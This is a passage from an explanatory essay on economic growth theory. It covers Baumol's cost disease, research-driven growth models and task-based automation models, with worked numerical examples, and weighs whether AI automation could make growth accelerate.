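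Oulton compares two economies. In one of them, consumers buy cars and haircuts, and Baumol's argument holds: as labour moves to hairdressing, growth falls towards the rate of progress there. In the other, consumers buy only cars, and car makers use labour and business services. Better car-making raises car output directly. Better business services raise it too, because a given number of accountants and consultants can then serve more production. With a constant workforce and perfect competition,

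growth of car output = progress in car-making + (share of business services in car makers' costs × progress in business services).

Suppose that productivity grows by 2% a year in car-making and 0.5% in business services. If business services rise from 10% to 30% of car-making costs, the overall growth rate rises from 2.05% to 2.15%. Growth increases even though labour has moved into the slower industry, because the move adds to the contribution of business services without reducing that of car-making.

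This result requires productivity in business services to be growing. It also requires the elasticity of substitution between those services and labour within the car industry to be above one, or else car makers would spend a smaller share of their costs on the services as these became cheaper. The United States may not have met the first condition. On Oulton's figures, output per hour in American finance and business services fell by 0.08% a year between 1973 and 1996, though he thinks measurement errors for services are probably large.

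Hartwig and Krämer (2019), in *The 'Growth Disease' at 50*, accept the logic of Oulton's argument. But households will always buy some services directly, and Baumol's original reasoning still applies to these. In Hiroaki Sasaki's 2007 model, both firms and households buy services, and growth declines in the long run whatever the elasticity of substitution between labour and services in production. Oulton's effect also cannot cause a lasting acceleration, because the cost share of business services cannot exceed 100%. In the example, this limits the growth rate to 2.5%.

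### Real limits and measured growth

Baumol's conclusion seems to conflict with the steady growth that Kaldor described. In 2007, Rachel Ngai and Christopher Pissarides proposed a model that could reconcile the two. The elasticity of substitution between consumer products in the model is below one, so workers keep moving to the sectors with slow productivity growth, yet total output grows at a constant rate.

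The constant rate depends on the unit used to measure output. Ngai and Pissarides use manufactured goods, which also serve as capital in their model. In the economy of lessons and radios with fixed proportions, the income of the 100 workers would buy 100 radios in year 0 and 1,218 in year 50. Income grows by 5% a year for ever when measured in radios, but by year 50 it is growing by only 0.4% a year when measured in the equal numbers of lessons and radios that people want. Duernecker and colleagues warn that many models of this kind appear to have no slowdown for this reason, and that the slowdown returns when economists measure the model's GDP the way statistical agencies measure actual GDP.

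Those agencies weight the growth of each product by its share of current spending. The choice of weights makes no difference in Baumol's fixed-ratio case, where all outputs grow at the same rate, but it matters a great deal when growth rates differ. In the economy with an elasticity of 0.5, radio output has risen from 50 to 271 a day by year 50 and is still growing by 3.1% a year, while the output of lessons has risen from 50 to 78 and is growing by 0.6%. But radios are now so cheap that they account for only 22% of spending, so GDP growth is 1.1% and falling. If the statisticians valued both products at their prices in year 0, the same quantities would give a growth rate of exactly 2.5% in every year.

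This example separates two claims that discussions of the Baumol effect often merge. The first, about production, is that people need the output of a slow sector, which limits how much they can gain from abundance elsewhere. The second, about measurement, is that GDP growth can stay modest while the output of some products multiplies, because those products count for less in GDP as they become cheap. Someone who hears that AI will add little to GDP growth needs to know which claim the forecaster has in mind, because low measured growth is compatible with radical change in many industries.

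People can have gained a lot over time even when growth in a given year is low. In the economy with an elasticity of 0.5, real consumption in year 50 is 2.4 times its initial level. Centuries later, growth is practically zero and people are nearly four times as rich as they were at the start. With an elasticity of 0.9, they could be about a thousand times as rich as at the start by the time growth had almost stopped.

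In the example, adding up the growth of all the years recovers the whole gain, so GDP does not conceal it. This also means that the fourfold ceiling is real, because it comes from the scarcity of lessons, and changing the weights would not let people have more of them. Outside the example, the sum is a reliable guide to living standards only if people divide their spending in the same way whether they are rich or poor, and if statisticians capture new products and better quality. Neither condition holds well. Richer households spend a larger share of their income on some services, and Nordhaus's history of lighting, for example, describes a huge improvement that mostly does not show up in GDP.

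### Whether a slow sector stays slow

Duernecker and colleagues also projected the Baumol effect forward to 2089. They divided the economy into goods, progressive services and stagnant services, and assumed that productivity in each would keep growing at its average rate of recent decades. Using averages from 1979 to 2019, they projected that labour productivity growth would fall only from 0.99% a year in 2019–2039 to 0.89% in 2069–2089. Even if productivity in stagnant services did not grow at all, labour productivity growth would fall only from 0.73% to 0.65% between the same periods.

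They give two reasons why the slowdown is so small. First, most of the past effect came from the move out of goods production, whose share of the economy had already fallen from 45% in 1947 to 20% in 2019. Second, they estimate that progressive and stagnant services are substitutes, with an elasticity of 1.029. In their model, stagnant services with very low productivity growth would therefore eventually lose their customers to progressive ones, so growth could not fall to zero.

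The conclusion about the very long run depends on the elasticity being above one. The figure of 1.029 is only slightly above it, and a version of the model with an elasticity of exactly one fits the national data almost as well. Survey data on household spending, however, support a value above one. The forecast to 2089 depends less on the exact figure, because the mix of services changes very slowly in either case. But it extends past productivity trends, so it cannot show how strongly stagnant services would hold back an economy in which other sectors suddenly grew much faster.

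Baumol's argument also requires the slow sectors to remain slow, and not all of his examples did. He cited retailing as a service that could not keep raising its productivity, despite the arrival of supermarkets and self-service. In Duernecker and colleagues' data, output per unit of labour in American retailing grew by 2.1% a year after the war, slightly faster than in the production of goods. His pessimism about education and hospitals has held up better, with growth of 0.65% and 0.1% a year, though poor measurement of quality may explain part of the slow growth. Of the 37 service industries in the data, 11 moved from the progressive to the stagnant group between the first and second halves of the period, and only four moved the other way.

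A product can also stop being essential. Baumol noted that recordings and broadcasts had become close substitutes for live performance, and that productivity in providing them had increased spectacularly. The more expensive a stagnant service becomes, the more an inventor can earn by finding an alternative, so the elasticity of substitution may change over time. Some services might remain hard to replace, for instance if people want their teacher or nurse to be human.

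Baumol's argument rules out acceleration for good only if there is at least one sector whose output people cannot replace and whose productivity growth always stays low. His model assumes such a sector, based on what machines could do in 1967. In the example where lessons and radios are consumed in fixed proportions, growth has fallen to 0.4% by year 50. If teachers' productivity then also began to grow by 5% a year, total growth would jump to 5% at once. If productivity growth in both sectors kept rising, total growth would accelerate without limit, and the slow sector would only have delayed this by fifty years.

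## 1986 to 1998: research enters the models, with people as its scarce input

Solow and Baumol both took the rate of technical progress as given. Their models therefore could not explain why technology improves by 2% a year instead of 1% or 10%, or whether a richer economy, which can afford more research, would improve its technology faster. From the mid-1980s, economists made technology an outcome of the model by adding an equation for research. But ideas give an economy increasing returns, which can easily make growth accelerate, so each author now needed some way to prevent that.

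### Why ideas bring increasing returns

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a tool, which only one worker can use at a time. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Paul Romer gives the example of a firm whose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte hard disk. One factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 disks a year. To double production, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also doubled the design work and obtained a 30-megabyte disk, the two factories would have produced three times as much storage as the first factory did with the original design. Production therefore has constant returns to factories and workers alone, but increasing returns to factories, workers and ideas together.

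Someone has to pay for new ideas, but under constant returns, wages and the rent on capital use up all output, leaving nothing for the inventor. Solow avoided the problem by treating technology as free to every firm. In Romer's model, inventors instead hold patents, which let them charge more than the cost of production. Even so, most of the benefit goes to others. Trammell and Korinek cite William Nordhaus's estimate that innovating firms receive only about 2% of the value they create.

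Increasing returns lead to accelerating growth only if an economy can use its output to increase enough of its inputs. Suppose output is √(K × A × L), where K is capital, A is technology and L is the number of workers. Doubling all three multiplies output by 2.8, so an economy that could turn output into more capital, technology and workers would grow faster and faster. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling capital and technology only doubles output, and growth need not accelerate.

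### Romer's first model: growth that rises to a limit

Romer wanted his first model to produce a rising growth rate. In *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986), he looked at the country with the highest productivity in each period since 1700. Output per hour fell by 0.07% a year in the Netherlands between 1700 and 1785. In Britain, it grew by 0.5% a year from 1785 to 1820 and by 1.4% a year from 1820 to 1890. In the United States, it grew by 2.3% a year from 1890 to 1979.

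The evidence from single countries depended on the starting date. For the United States from 1800 onwards, Romer estimated a 68% chance that the later of two randomly chosen decades had faster growth, and the upward trend was statistically significant. With data from 1870 onwards, the figure was 56% and the trend was no longer significant, so economists who began their charts in 1870 saw constant growth.

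In Romer's model, people obtain knowledge by giving up consumption, and each addition to knowledge raises output by more than the last. To keep growth from accelerating without limit, Romer assumed that research has diminishing returns, strong enough to set a maximum growth rate for knowledge. If that maximum is 5%, for example, growth might rise for a long time, from 2% to 4% and later to 4.9%, but it could never exceed 5%.

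Romer's earlier model tied knowledge to physical capital in fixed proportions to keep the mathematics simple, so investment in machines automatically increased knowledge. In a paper published by the Brookings Institution, Romer (1990) withdrew his earlier claim that capital accumulation drives long-run growth. His new model had a separate research sector.

### A fixed number of researchers and an exact exponent

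Most models of research since then use some version of the equation

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ,

where A is the level of technology, R is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well extra research effort pays. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, while a lower value means that they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If it is positive, the same research effort yields a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances.

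Romer set λ to one and β to zero. The research input in his model is human capital, meaning people's education and training, and its total is fixed. An engineer today has as much human capital as one with the same education a century ago, but can learn from a hundred more years of designs. Romer assumed that her productivity is proportional to the number of existing designs. A constant research staff then raises technology by a constant percentage each year.

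The next table shows how much depends on the word "exactly". In each economy, the number of researchers is constant, and technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in year 50 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Growth rate in year 50 | 1.3% | 2% | 4% |
| Technology in year 100 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| Growth rate in year 100 | 1% | 2% | infinite |

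Growth fades if ideas get even slightly harder to find, and becomes a Type II explosion if they get easier to find. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result". He defended the assumption by arguing that recent history gave no sign of research opportunities running out, and that the distant future had little bearing on his main question of how policy and market size affect growth.

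He also acknowledged that he assumed a fixed supply of human capital largely for technical reasons, since constant growth rates are easier to analyse. He left machines out of research entirely, and called this an extreme version of the plausible view that research relies heavily on skilled people. In this model, a subsidy for research raises long-run growth, but a subsidy for machines does not. A larger stock of human capital also raises growth permanently, a prediction that was soon challenged.

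### More researchers, but no faster growth

The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s, and in Japan from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. With Romer's exponents, a fivefold increase in researchers should have raised American productivity growth fivefold, for instance from 2% to 10% a year. But Charles Jones's *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995) found no clear trend in productivity growth in the United States or Germany, and a decline in France and Japan.

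Jones also imagined an economist in 1929 who extends the American growth trend since 1880 to 1987. The forecast of GDP per person would have been only about 5% too high. The estimates are imprecise, and the statistical test cannot rule out that average growth was up to 1.9 percentage points higher after 1950 than before 1929, but even that is far less than a fivefold increase. Ideas cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit to study, but the number of researchers rose in all four countries, and Jones reached the same conclusion when he treated them as one economy.

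The AK models of the 1980s also fit the evidence poorly. They imply that a permanent increase in investment raises growth permanently, but Jones estimated that the effect lasts no more than eight to ten years.

His remedy was to let β be positive. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, kept most of Romer's model but made long-run growth depend on population growth. The research equation shows why. For technology to grow at a constant rate g, the product A^(−β) × R^λ has to stay constant. If the number of researchers grows at the rate n, the factor R^λ rises at the rate λ × n, while A^(−β) falls at the rate β × g. The two cancel out when

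g = (λ/β) × n.

Suppose population grows by 1% a year and λ/β is 1/3, close to what later US estimates imply. Technology then grows by 0.33% a year and doubles about every 210 years, during which the number of researchers increases eightfold. The growth rate is also stable, because if technology runs ahead of this path, new ideas become harder to find and growth slows until the number of researchers catches up.

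Past growth was faster than this because the number of researchers grew much faster than the population. Between 1950 and the late 1980s, the number of American researchers rose by about 4% a year, which would support technology growth of about 1.4% with the same λ/β. But the share of people who do research cannot rise for ever, and once it stops rising, growth falls towards 0.33%. If the number of researchers stopped growing, growth would fall gradually towards zero. With λ = 1 and β = 3, it would drop from 2% to 0.5% within 50 years.

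Research subsidies have a much smaller effect here than in Romer's model. If a government permanently doubles the share of people who do research, technology grows faster for a while and ends up 26% higher than it would have been, but its growth rate returns to 0.33%. Like saving in Solow's model, research effort affects the long-run level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

If β had been zero, a growing number of researchers would have made the growth rate grow exponentially. According to Trammell and Korinek, output then undergoes a Type I explosion as long as research also improves machines. If it does not, the capital stock eventually cannot keep up.

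### Spreading researchers over more products

Some economists disliked the conclusion that policy cannot affect long-run growth, and looked for another way to explain the flat record. Alwyn Young, in *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998), and several others proposed that a larger population develops more kinds of products. If 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, each product has ten researchers. If the population, researchers and products all double, each product still has ten, so productivity growth does not change. In these models, growth can continue without population growth, and more research per product permanently raises the growth rate.

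*Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?* (Jones 1998) showed that this result depends on two exact values instead of one. Within each product, β still has to be zero, and the number of products has to rise in exact proportion to the population. If the number of products rises more slowly than that, researchers per product increase and growth accelerates again. If it rises faster, research on each product declines, and long-run growth again depends on population growth.

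### Research bought with output

Laboratories also need buildings, instruments and computers. In 1991, Luis Rivera-Batiz and Romer introduced the name "lab equipment" for models in which firms pay for research with ordinary output instead of hiring from a fixed pool of researchers. People still help to make that output, but it can now buy more research, which improves technology and raises output again.

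The research equation shows how strong this feedback is. Suppose that the economy spends a constant fraction of its output on research. Once the capital stock has adjusted, output is proportional to A × L, so the research input grows at g + n instead of n. Steady growth now requires β × g = λ × (g + n), or

g = λ × n/(β − λ).

This works only if λ is smaller than β. The table compares the two kinds of research for a population that grows by 1% a year.

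| λ/β | Growth of technology when people do the research | Growth of technology when output buys the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 2/3 | 0.67% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1 | 1% | accelerates without limit (Type I) |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | becomes infinite at a finite date (Type II) |

When ideas quickly become harder to find, allowing the feedback makes little difference to growth. As λ/β approaches one, however, it turns moderate growth into very fast growth, and when λ/β is one or more, it makes growth explosive.

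In the simplest lab equipment model, each new design costs a fixed amount of output, so λ and β both equal one. Growth is constant if the population is constant, but accelerates if the population grows. Holding the population constant or choosing a λ below β can prevent acceleration, but neither choice follows from the idea that output pays for research.

### Inventions that stay profitable for a shorter time

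Competition between innovators can also restrain the feedback. In Romer's 1990 model, patents last forever and new products never make old ones obsolete. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a model of "creative destruction", in which each innovator earns profits only until someone else invents a better version. Faster innovation shortens this period and so makes an invention worth less to its owner.

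Suppose an invention earns 10 a year and the interest rate is 5%. If no rival ever replaces it, it is worth 10/0.05 = 200. If rivals replace it at random, at an average rate of μ per year, it is worth 10/(0.05 + μ), which is 67 if inventions last ten years on average and 9.5 if they last one. When an invention costs 60 to develop, firms add research until inventions last about nine years on average. The economy may have the resources for more research than that, but no firm can profit from it. Fast growth also tends to raise interest rates in these models, which reduces the value of future profits further.

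This limit fixes the pace of innovation only as long as the cost of an invention stays the same relative to the profit. If the cost fell from 60 to 30, firms would innovate until the average invention lasted only three and a half years, and if it kept falling, the pace would keep rising. The limit also applies only to research that firms do for profit, and a government could pay for more.

### When output produced more people

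In all of these models, income does not affect population growth, though it probably did for most of history. People were then an accumulable input, because growing more food led to more people. When a farming society found a way to do so, more children survived, and the population grew until income per person fell back to near subsistence.

Michael Kremer explored the consequences in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). A simple version of his argument assumes that land is fixed, output equals √(A × L), and output per person always returns to the same subsistence level. Population must then rise in proportion to technology, and so must the number of people who might have a new idea. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to A^(λ − β), which produces a Type II explosion whenever λ exceeds β. With Romer's values, λ = 1 and β = 0, the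 growth rate doubles each time the population doubles.

The equation that fails for the twentieth century fits earlier times quite well. As Jones notes, Kremer found the prediction of accelerating growth consistent with the evidence from before 1900, and showed that the same evidence also fits a model in which ideas get harder to find. In that model, growth still accelerates only if better technology raises population enough. In the example, where land receives half of all income, a λ/β of 1/3 would be too low for acceleration. With that ratio, growth accelerates only if land's share is below a quarter, because a smaller share lets technical progress support a larger increase in population. Someone who accepts both Kremer's explanation and the modern estimates of λ/β has to assume either that land played a small role or that ideas were once easier to find.

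Kremer also compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, technology was most advanced in the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa, then the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. Their populations ranked in the same order. The comparison covers only a few regions, which differed in many ways besides population, but it does not depend on estimates of ancient growth rates.

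In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a curve of this kind to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) reports that in Roodman's data, annual growth passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in the early 1900s. The first tenfold increase took 6,400 years and the second about 500. If world output kept following the curve, it would become infinite by 2047.

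The early part of this record is very uncertain. In a textbook chapter, the economist Bradford DeLong calls the information "scattered and imperfect". He puts world population at perhaps 5 million in 5000 BCE and 900 million in 1800, an average growth rate below 0.1% a year. For most of that time, estimates of world output are little more than population estimates multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence. With so few data points, it is hard to tell a continuous acceleration from a few separate steps, such as the arrival of farming and industry. Growth was clearly much slower before 1800 than after, but the exact shape of the curve is a weak basis for predicting a date.

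The curve also omits the demographic transition. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as they became richer. Davidson argues that growth had accelerated because higher output led to more people, who had more ideas. On this account, growth in these countries has been roughly constant since about 1900 because the transition broke the link from output to people.

The timing fits, but the models do not explain why the rate then stayed near 2%. Romer got a constant rate by fixing the supply of human capital and setting β to exactly zero. Jones got one by letting the number of researchers grow with a population that does not respond to income. Both models were built to produce constant growth, and they did so by keeping researchers scarce. That assumption is reasonable for the past century, when people did the research and higher incomes did not lead to more people.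 It would no longer hold if firms could buy machines that do the same research.

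## 1998 to 2019: automation one task at a time

Solow's model and its successors use one number for the whole economy, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, to describe how well machines replace people. But firms replace people in some tasks and not others. A warehouse that buys a conveyor belt no longer needs people to carry boxes, but it still needs them to check orders and deal with drivers.

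Economists had begun to model automation directly by the early 1960s, and from the late 1990s they used such models to study growth. The models treat production as a set of tasks, each of which can be done by either labour or capital. In a task that machines can do, a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker. But one task can still be a poor substitute for another. A restaurant with a dishwashing machine, for example, needs a cook as much as before. In these models, automation means that machines become able to do one more task. Its effect on growth depends largely on the task elasticity, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

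### Two early growth models

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) studied inventions that let firms replace workers with machines. If a machine costs $20,000 a year and replaces one worker, firms will buy it where the wage is $30,000 but not where it is $10,000. Only highly productive countries therefore adopt such inventions, which widens their lead over poor countries.

Aghion and colleagues restate the model to show what it implies for growth. The task elasticity is one, so each task always receives the same share of spending. Adding up the tasks gives the Cobb-Douglas function Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where α is the share of spending that goes to automated tasks. If technology A improves at rate g, output per worker eventually grows at g/(1 − α). Growth exceeds g because better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new machines, and those machines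 raise output again. With g at 1%, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks, 2% when they do half and 10% when they do 90%.

Two centuries of automation should therefore have raised both the growth rate and the capital share. This conflicts with Kaldor's facts, so the model must leave out something that offsets automation.

Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, considered computers able to do human jobs. He chose numbers that he regarded as conservative. A 1% increase in labour raises output by 0.25%, a 1% increase in ordinary computers by 0.02% and a 1% increase in other capital by 0.5%. Population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1%. The price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. As long as computers are too expensive to replace people, the world economy grows by

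(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year.

Once they are cheap enough, the 0.25 that belonged to human labour moves to computers, and growth becomes

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

Growth then rises to 45% a year, so world output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The numerator of the formula increases because an input that is rapidly getting cheaper has replaced one that grows by 1.5% a year. The denominator shrinks because the economy can now accumulate more of its inputs. Growth stays at 45%, so it does not accelerate in the long run.

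Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. Growth then became extremely sensitive to automation. When machines took over less than 4% of labour's role, the economy's doubling time fell from 16 years to 13 months. At 4%, steady growth was no longer possible and the growth rate kept rising.

In both versions, wages first rise, because computers in some jobs make people in the other jobs more valuable. Wages may later fall as fast as computer prices, although people who own capital can still become richer. In another version, computers gradually take over many kinds of jobs, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage, and the boost to growth is at least as large.

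The 45% figure requires computer prices to keep halving every two years for as long as the fast growth lasts, and it depends heavily on a task elasticity of one. Hanson also considered the case where customers insist on human service in some jobs. If those jobs keep a fifth of labour's original weight in production, output still doubles every 27 months. The jobs slow growth but do not cap it, because a task elasticity of one keeps their share of spending fixed however scarce human work becomes relative to machine work. Hanson mentioned an extrapolation of past world growth that put the jump in growth at around 2025, with large uncertainty, but that date has passed without a jump.

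### Adding the Baumol effect

In a 2017 model, published as a book chapter in 2019, Aghion and colleagues kept Zeira's tasks but assumed that the elasticity of substitution between them was below one. This introduces the Baumol effect, with the tasks people still do as the slow sector.

The model is easiest to follow with a task elasticity of 0.5. Output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts of work that go into the tasks. The same formula gives a driver's average speed over a journey with stages of equal distance. Making one stage very fast saves at most the time that stage used to take, so the slow stages come to determine how long the trip takes.

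People can do every task, and machines can do a fraction b of them. In an automated task, one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour. Capital is plentiful enough for firms to use it in all the automated tasks, and because the tasks are alike, firms spread it evenly. Each automated task gets K/b units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) units of labour. Putting these amounts into the harmonic mean gives

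Y = 1 / [b²/K + (1 − b)²/L].

This is a CES production function with two inputs, effective capital K/b² and effective labour L/(1 − b)². When b is fixed, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is low for the whole economy, at 0.5, even though machines are perfect substitutes for people in every automated task.

The next table shows an economy with one unit of labour and 100 units of capital.

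| Tasks left to people | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective labour | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Effective capital | 400 | 178 | 131 | 114 |
| Output | 4.0 | 14.7 | 43 | 79 |
| Output if capital were unlimited | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

When capital is abundant, halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples output. Workers concentrate on half as many tasks, so each task gets twice as much labour. On the journey, there would be half as many slow stages, each driven at twice the speed, so the trip would take a quarter of the time.

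Aghion and colleagues show that automation augments labour and depletes capital when the task elasticity is below one. The same machines have to cover more tasks, so effective capital falls, while effective labour rises steeply. Trammell and Korinek describe the effect as making capital a better complement to labour. If the task elasticity were above one, automation would augment capital and deplete labour instead.

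Automation raises output only if each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour. Every case in the table meets this condition, but the gains with 100 units of capital shrink from left to right as machines become scarce too. To keep output growing, the economy has to accumulate capital while it automates.

### Centuries of automation at 2% growth

Under Uzawa's theorem, steady growth requires labour-augmenting technology, and in this model automation can supply it. Aghion and colleagues find that long-run growth equals the fraction of remaining human tasks automated each year divided by one minus the task elasticity. If machines take over 1% of those tasks each year and the elasticity is 0.5, effective labour grows by 2% a year, although the number of workers is constant and neither people nor machines get better at any task. With an elasticity of 0.9, growth would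 be 10%.

The table shows an economy that starts with half its tasks automated, saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Its capital stock has already adjusted to the pace of automation.

| Year | Tasks left to people | Growth rate | Labour share | Output (year 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.8% | 91% | 1 |
| 100 | 18% | 1.9% | 77% | 6.2 |
| 200 | 7% | 1.9% | 70% | 42 |
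| 300 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 67% | 295 |
| 500 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 65% | 15,700 |

After 500 years, people do one task in 300 but receive 65% of income. Machine work is so cheap that most spending goes on the few tasks that still need a person. A high and stable labour share is therefore not evidence that people still do most tasks.

The growth rate also doesn't show how far automation has gone. In the model, it hardly changes between years 200 and 500, while people lose 95% of the tasks they still had. In later slides on the model, Aghion and colleagues list the fraction of tasks automated today as an interesting open question. If the world resembles this model, a long record of 2% growth is consistent with almost any fraction.

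### How growth leaves the steady path

If people automate a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth rises to a higher constant rate. In the example, raising the fraction from 1% to 2% eventually raises growth from 2% to 4%, and a fraction of 5% leads to growth of 10%. Growth keeps accelerating only if the fraction keeps rising, and even then the supply of machines limits it. When machines do nearly everything, a unit of capital produces about one unit of output a year. Saving 20% of that output and replacing the 5% of capital that wears out leaves at most 15% growth. If people automate more than 7.5% of the remaining tasks each year, machines become the scarce input, the capital share approaches 100%, and growth approaches 15%.

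The other departure comes when machines take over the last task. Suppose this happens suddenly in year 100 of the example, when people still do 18% of the tasks. Output almost triples at once, because scarce human labour no longer limits it, and then grows by about 15% a year. The wage falls by 94%, since a worker is now worth no more than one unit of capital. If nothing else improves, growth stays at 15%. If machines also become 1% more productive each year, growth follows a Type I path and reaches 36% after seventy years. These percentages depend on the chosen saving rate and the assumption that a unit of capital matches a unit of labour, so they don't indicate how large a real acceleration would be.

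Suppose instead that machines can never do some of the tasks. Once machines have taken over all the others, effective labour stops growing. Output in the example then levels off at about 22 times its initial value if 10% of the tasks always need people, and at about 2,060 times if 1% do. If people keep getting better at the remaining tasks, output keeps growing, but its growth rate falls to the rate at which they improve. In the same way, growth in the economy of lessons and radios falls to the rate at which teachers improve.

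Hanson's economy kept growing by about 31% a year even though some jobs were permanently human. In this example, the same kind of jobs eventually stop growth unless people get better at them. The results differ mainly because the task elasticity is one in his model and 0.5 here.

### Fitting the model to stable capital shares

In the long example, the capital share rises from 9% to 35%, whereas the actual US share was roughly constant for much of the twentieth century. With a task elasticity of 0.5, capital income divided by wages equals (b/(1 − b))² × L/K, where b is the share of tasks done by machines. Automation therefore raises the capital share, while capital accumulation lowers it by making automated goods cheaper. If b rises from 75% to 80%, the first factor rises from 9 to 16, and capital per worker has to grow by 78% to restore the original shares.

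Aghion and colleagues simulate several histories in which the two forces balance, at least for a time. In one, as in the example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and the capital share levels off at about a third. This requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, but in reality the machines themselves also improved, from the plough to the tractor to the combine harvester.

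Another simulation adds general technical progress of 2% a year and sets the pace of automation so that the capital share stays constant for 150 years. Growth accelerates throughout those years, so the simulation matches Kaldor's stable shares but not his steady growth. With constant shares, the growth rate equals the rate of technical progress plus b times the growth rate of capital, so capital accumulation contributes more to growth as b rises.

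A third version alternates between 30 years of automation and 30 years without it, while general technology improves by 0.4% a year. It produces periods of slow growth with a high capital share, which the economists find superficially similar to recent US experience. They also considered a case in which growth stays steady because machines improve at exactly the rate at which automation dilutes capital, but this seemed to them an unlikely coincidence. Trammell and Korinek point to a later model by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu in which improvements in machines offset the dilution at all times.

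Aghion and colleagues choose the path of automation themselves in all three simulations because, they say, economists know too little about how automation happens to derive its pace. The simulations therefore show that automation can coexist with something like the historical record, but not why it did or whether it will continue to. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) lets the pace depend on the data available for each task. When tasks are gross complements or weak substitutes in that model, automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect, and the capital share rises.

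The evidence on capital shares does not settle which force is stronger. The US capital share has risen since about 2000 in many industries, including agriculture, construction and retail trade, as one would expect if automation had sped up. But Aghion and colleagues list other possible causes, such as weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms. They also found little correlation across industries between robot adoption and changes in the capital share from 2004 to 2014. Carmakers bought more than 56% of new industrial robots in 2014, so most other industries had few robots whose effect could be measured.

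### Objections to a singularity

Complete automation would remove the limit set by human labour, but Aghion and colleagues name several other obstacles to explosive growth.

New ideas may become harder to find. Part of the difficulty for human researchers is how much they must learn before they can contribute, and a machine that can absorb far more knowledge might avoid this problem. But if researchers make the best discoveries first, leaving fewer for later, a better researcher would not change what remains to be discovered.

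Machines may also improve very little at some essential task, as in the earlier example of power plants. Even if a superintelligent machine made thinking almost free, the direct effect on output would be modest if output also required physical work that improved slowly. The effect would be larger if the machine could also find better ways to do physical work, but natural laws might prevent this.

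This objection applies more strongly to a Type II explosion than to fast growth. People can build more power plants even if the plants remain inefficient. Aghion and colleagues accept that if machines can do all the slow tasks cheaply, output may still grow in proportion to capital, as in the AK model, and even accelerate if those tasks improve somewhat. A slow task can stop growth altogether only if it depends on something that people cannot accumulate, such as land.

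Creative destruction may also weaken the incentive to do research. In another of their models, each invention needs a step that machines can do and then a step that requires human researchers. Faster machines shorten the time each invention stays profitable, so firms employ fewer researchers and growth can slow. Because the second step requires people, the argument does not cover research that machines do from start to finish.

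Later economists have disputed how much such bottlenecks limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), for example, cites a model in which a singularity is possible despite them if task automation advances fast enough.

### New tasks for people

These models assume a fixed list of tasks, but web developers and data scientists do work that did not exist a century ago. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models researchers who choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones in which people have the advantage. Suppose machines do 60 of an economy's 100 tasks. If they take over 12 more while 20 new human tasks appear, they do 72 out of 120, which is still 60%. The capital share and the growth rate can then remain stable while automation continues indefinitely.

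Prices help keep the two kinds of research in balance. Automation reduces the cost of producing with labour, so replacing more workers saves firms less money and inventing new work for people becomes more profitable. In a shorter brief, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) call this a powerful force but say nothing guarantees it will be strong enough. In the full model, firms automate every task if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run.

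Trammell and Korinek accept that new tasks have offset part of the effect of automation. They add that extrapolating from the tasks in today's occupational catalogues may make full automation look closer than it is, because the catalogues omit work not yet invented. But they doubt that new tasks can protect human work for ever, because every task people can do draws on a finite set of physical and mental abilities. Machines that matched all these abilities could also do any new task as soon as someone thought of it.

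Past experience only helps so much in judging this reply, because the machines of the last two centuries matched only some human abilities, and displaced workers could move to tasks that used the others. The reply also depends on what the machines cost, since a robot that can do a job but costs more than the worker will not replace anyone.

Even a machine that matched human abilities would not be a substitute where customers pay partly for a person to do the work, as parents may do in childcare and spectators in sport. Such jobs could keep people employed, but they would hold down long-run growth only if customers were unwilling to switch from these services to what machines produce.

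## 2014 to 2025: is capital a substitute for labour in the data?

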